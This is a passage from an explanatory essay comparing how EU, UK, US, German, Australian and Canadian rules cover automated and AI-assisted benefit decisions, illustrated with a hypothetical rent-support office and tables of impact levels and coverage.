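- detecting departures from earlier decision patterns, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or translating a file

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. The quick refusal therefore stays in the high-risk category, while the summary could plausibly qualify as preparation. But a summary that omits the sentence saying the March payment was severance may determine the outcome without proposing one. The company that develops the system makes the initial assessment of whether it is high-risk, usually before any official has used it. The company can predict what the software will produce but not whether tired officials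 will stop opening the original letters.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires an official to approve each refusal. An office could automate its decisions and still meet Article 14, but it would also need to comply with the GDPR.

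Neither article yet imposes high-risk duties on a benefits office, because an amendment to the EU AI Act postponed the duties for the listed uses, including benefits, to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the deal that the EU institutions reached on the amendment in May 2026. Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June.

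In the United States, a White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. This applies whether or not a person oversees or approves the decision. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who operate them, and offer human review or an appeal where appropriate. The memorandum doesn't bind cities or states, and a later administration can replace it without a vote in Congress.

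A "principal basis" is a stricter test than a "material influence". The bail trial in Wisconsin illustrates the difference, although neither the AI Act nor the memorandum applies to that court. Seeing the tool's advice changed some of the judge's decisions, which is arguably a material influence. But the judge's decisions usually matched the advice even when the judge hadn't seen it, so it would be hard to call the advice the principal basis of most decisions.

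Both sets of rules apply only to AI and exclude software that merely follows rules written by people. The software that calculates the presumed debt only divides by twelve and then makes a comparison, so it would probably fall outside both sets of rules, however many tenants received a demand for money.

### Discretion in Germany, disclosure in Australia

German law draws the line by the kind of decision, not by how much the machine influences it. Since 2017, the federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to fully automate a decision if another legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. If the law lets officials consider "exceptional hardship", the authority can't fully automate a refusal under this rule, however accurate its software is.

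The German tax code lets a tax office issue an assessment fully automatically unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. One such reason is that the taxpayer has written in a free-text field meant for unusual circumstances. The code also requires the tax offices' risk-management systems to send a sufficient number of randomly chosen cases to officials. German social law has a similar exception for cases that need an official, and it requires authorities to consider relevant facts a person supplies that the automated procedure would miss.

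This variant suits the tenant with severance pay better than the general rule does. A definition of income may leave the official no discretion, so the general rule wouldn't stop software from applying it. A free-text field would let the tenant write "the March payment was severance", which could lead an official to review her file before the refusal goes out. But she has to know that the office would consider the payment unusual. If she thinks of it as ordinary pay from her employer, she will leave the field blank, and an official is then more likely to find the mistake through the random checks.

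Australia's federal Privacy Act requires the organisations it covers, including federal agencies, to disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. The duty covers decisions that could significantly affect a person's rights or interests, if a computer program uses personal information to make the decision or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The policy must state what kinds of personal information the programs use and what kinds of decisions they make or contribute to.

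The wording covers much more than full automation, but the duty is light. It doesn't give anyone the right to have a human decide, and a tenant can't learn from a general statement in a privacy policy that software refused her claim. The duty will mainly help journalists, campaigners and lawyers, who can compare what agencies disclose with what they do.

### Canada's directive on automated decisions

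Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which is binding on federal departments, comes closest to covering all four levels. According to the Government of Canada, it applies whether a system makes an administrative decision alone or contributes at any point in the process. It therefore covers systems that summarize a client's file, produce a score or recommendation, or match records and present them to an officer, even if the officer makes the final decision. It applies regardless of the technique used, so a table of fixed rules can qualify as well as a language model.

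The directive covers systems that assist or replace an officer's judgement, but not those that only calculate, perform clerical tasks or apply criteria that a law spells out. For example, it does not cover software that excludes applicants under 18 if the regulation sets that age.

If the rent-support office were a Canadian federal department, the directive would cover the recommendation on eligibility and register matching that presents records to an official. It would not cover software that checks whether the tenant had filled in every field, or the calculation of a monthly amount from a published formula.

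Whether the directive covers a step can depend on who defined income. If the law defined it as everything an employer reports, software that counted the severance payment would merely be applying the law, and the directive wouldn't cover that step. If staff had written the definition, they would have used their own judgement, and the software would be in scope. The tenant loses her support in both cases, and a legislator's bad definition may even harm more people than an official's, since the office can't correct it on its own. The presumed debt is easier to classify. Where the law requires actual monthly income, spreading income evenly across the months is an assumption that somebody chose, so the program does replace judgement.

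The directive also applies to pilots that affect real clients. It would have covered the summary tool in the Home Office's asylum trials from the first live case, but not a test on sample data. Departments must also treat an older system as new, and so covered by the directive, if they change its scope or functionality in a way that could affect decisions, for example by using it on a different group of people. Retraining a model doesn't count if its capabilities stay much the same. A threshold change like Allegheny County's would arguably count, since it altered which reports the software handled by default.

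What a department must do depends on the system's likely impact, which it estimates with a questionnaire. Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, as well as how long an effect lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. There are 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers give a raw score as a percentage of the maximum, and each quarter of the scale corresponds to one of four impact levels:

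| Impact level | Score | Expected effects | Who may make the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Up to 25% | Little or none; brief and reversible | The system |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | The system |
| III | 51–75% | High; lasting and hard to reverse | A person |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high; permanent | A person |

The last column follows the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* as it stood before its latest amendment on 24 June 2025. At levels III and IV, that version also required people to intervene at specific points in the process. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the 2025 changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior managers, and better testing and monitoring. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated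 Decision-Making* (2024), would have required departments to approve the impact assessment as well as complete and publish it. Neither description suggests that the government dropped the division between levels II and III.

That division depends partly on the points a department earns for reducing risk. If it earns at least 80 percent of those available, the tool deducts 15 percent from the raw score. A system with a raw score of 55 percent falls from level III to level II, where the rule no longer requires a person to make the final decision. A department earns some of the points for real precautions, such as testing for bias, and others for consulting experts and documenting the system. Consultation and documentation don't make a wrong refusal any easier for the tenant to reverse, and the difficulty of reversing a decision was one of the reasons for requiring a person to make it.

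Other duties grow with the level. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, systems at levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review. Before the amendment, departments also had to notify clients of automation at these levels, and they needed approval for a new system from their most senior official at level III and from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, at level IV.

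These are minimum requirements, and a department can be stricter. Canada's visa software is rated level II, or moderate impact. According to the table, the immigration department could have let the software refuse applicants at that level, but it allows the software to give only favourable answers on eligibility.

The directive's weak point is the human decision at levels III and IV. The earlier text required a person to make the final decision but did not define how much thought that involves, so an official who approves a refusal in six seconds would meet the requirement. Departments must train staff at these levels to review and explain a system's results, but this helps only if the staff also have time to do so. Canada's rules cover far more systems than the UK's, but the UK's test is better suited to detecting human approval given without real review.

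The directive also has large gaps in coverage. It applies to about 97 federal institutions but not to provinces or cities, where many people apply for benefits. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several federal benefits, is outside it by law. The directive also excludes national security systems and any system that predates April 2020 and has not changed significantly. A department that breaks the rules answers to the Treasury Board, and an affected person generally has to rely on the existing appeals and court actions for that decision.

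### Three systems under seven sets of rules

The table shows how each set of rules would apply if the rent-support office were subject to it. Most of the answers are probable readings of the rules, since no court has ruled on these invented systems.

| Rules | The summary | The quick refusal | The presumed debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Not covered, as long as the official weighs the claim herself | Probably prohibited unless a law authorises it, because the approval is a token gesture | Prohibited unless a law authorises it with safeguards |
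| UK Act (in force since February 2026) | Not covered, on the same condition | Probably solely automated, so the tenant may challenge it | Solely automated, so the tenant may challenge it |
| EU AI Act (high-risk duties from December 2027) | Probably exempt as preparation | High-risk | Probably not an AI system |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Covered only if officials rely mainly on the summary | High-impact, despite the approval | Probably not AI |
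| Canada's directive (amended June 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Germany's general rule (in force) | Not restricted | Not restricted, since an official formally decides | Allowed only if a law permits it and officials have no discretion |
| Australia's disclosure duty (from December 2026) | Covered if it is closely enough tied to the decision | Named in the privacy policy | Named in the privacy policy |

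Only Canada's directive clearly covers all three systems. AI-specific laws are likely not to cover the system that presumes a debt, although it is the closest of the three to a scheme that did enormous harm. General privacy laws do cover it, because they apply to automated processing of any kind. They are less likely to cover the system that writes a summary, because it changes what the official knows but leaves the decision to her.

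### What a sharp line at "solely" invites

A law that prohibits only "solely" automated decisions gives an office a reason to add an official who approves decisions without checking them. Suppose the rent-support office has 2,000 proposed refusals a month. At six seconds each, an official can approve them all in 3 hours and 20 minutes. Checking each for half an hour would take 1,000 hours, and the office has only 750 hours available. If clicking to approve were enough to avoid the prohibition, a manager could save hundreds of hours by skipping the checks, and tenants would gain nothing from the official's involvement.

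The incentive also disadvantages offices that are open about automating. They have to find a legal basis and set up safeguards, while an office that uses the same software but has an official click to approve the result may claim that it needs neither. A tenant of the second office could end up with fewer rights than a tenant of the first, even though nobody has read either tenant's file.

Requiring "meaningful" involvement removes much of this advantage on paper. In practice, the evidence of how involved the official was is in the office's logs. The tenant sees only a letter with the official's name on it, so she has no reason to suspect that the official spent six seconds on her claim. The GDPR requires the office to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a regulator can demand the logs, but it has to decide to investigate and can't investigate every office.

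Offices can also move authority to an earlier step, for example by having a program flag claims and officials decide only the flagged ones. The SCHUFA ruling helps where the later decision draws strongly on the earlier output. It helps less if officials judge the flagged claims independently, because the unfairness is then in whose claims were flagged.

There is still a case for regulating only "solely" automated decisions, because the limit is fairly easy to explain and directs attention to decisions in which nobody could have noticed an error. Michigan's review gives this some support. Fraud findings that an investigator had also handled were wrong less often than those the computer made alone, though the cases may not have been comparable. But almost half of the findings involving an investigator were still wrong, which is the best argument for also covering partly automated decisions.

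### Whether to cover every level

Canada's approach avoids arguments about whether a person or a machine made the decision. A department has to assess its summary tool even if everyone agrees that it only informs. This is useful because summaries can be wrong or incomplete, as the British asylum pilots showed. The broad coverage also means that departments don't avoid the rules by adding a token human approval. Because the duties depend on impact, a harmless sorting tool doesn't need the same controls as software that stops someone's income.

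Assessing every tool takes time, however. Suppose the office has 20 small tools and each assessment takes 40 hours. The total is 800 hours, more than its five officials work in a month. If the office takes those hours from checking claims, tenants may be worse off. Staff who fill in the same questionnaire for a search function and for a system that refuses claims may also come to treat it as a formality. Others may avoid the process by using an ordinary chatbot without telling anyone, as some British caseworkers did, which leaves the office with no assessment and no record.

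A wide scope doesn't end disputes about boundaries either. People argue about what "judgement" means instead of what "solely" means, as the definition of income showed. That seems the better argument to have, because to settle it the department has to examine what its software assumes about people and who chose those assumptions, rather than the role of an official who may have had little influence over the result.

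The objection about staff time is strongest against a full review of every tool, and much weaker against a short entry for each. An entry that lists the tool, the step it serves and what happens if no official acts might take an hour to write, or 20 hours for all 20 tools. The office could then spend most of its effort on outputs that can stop a payment or create a debt. It would still need to check samples of the other outputs, including the summaries.
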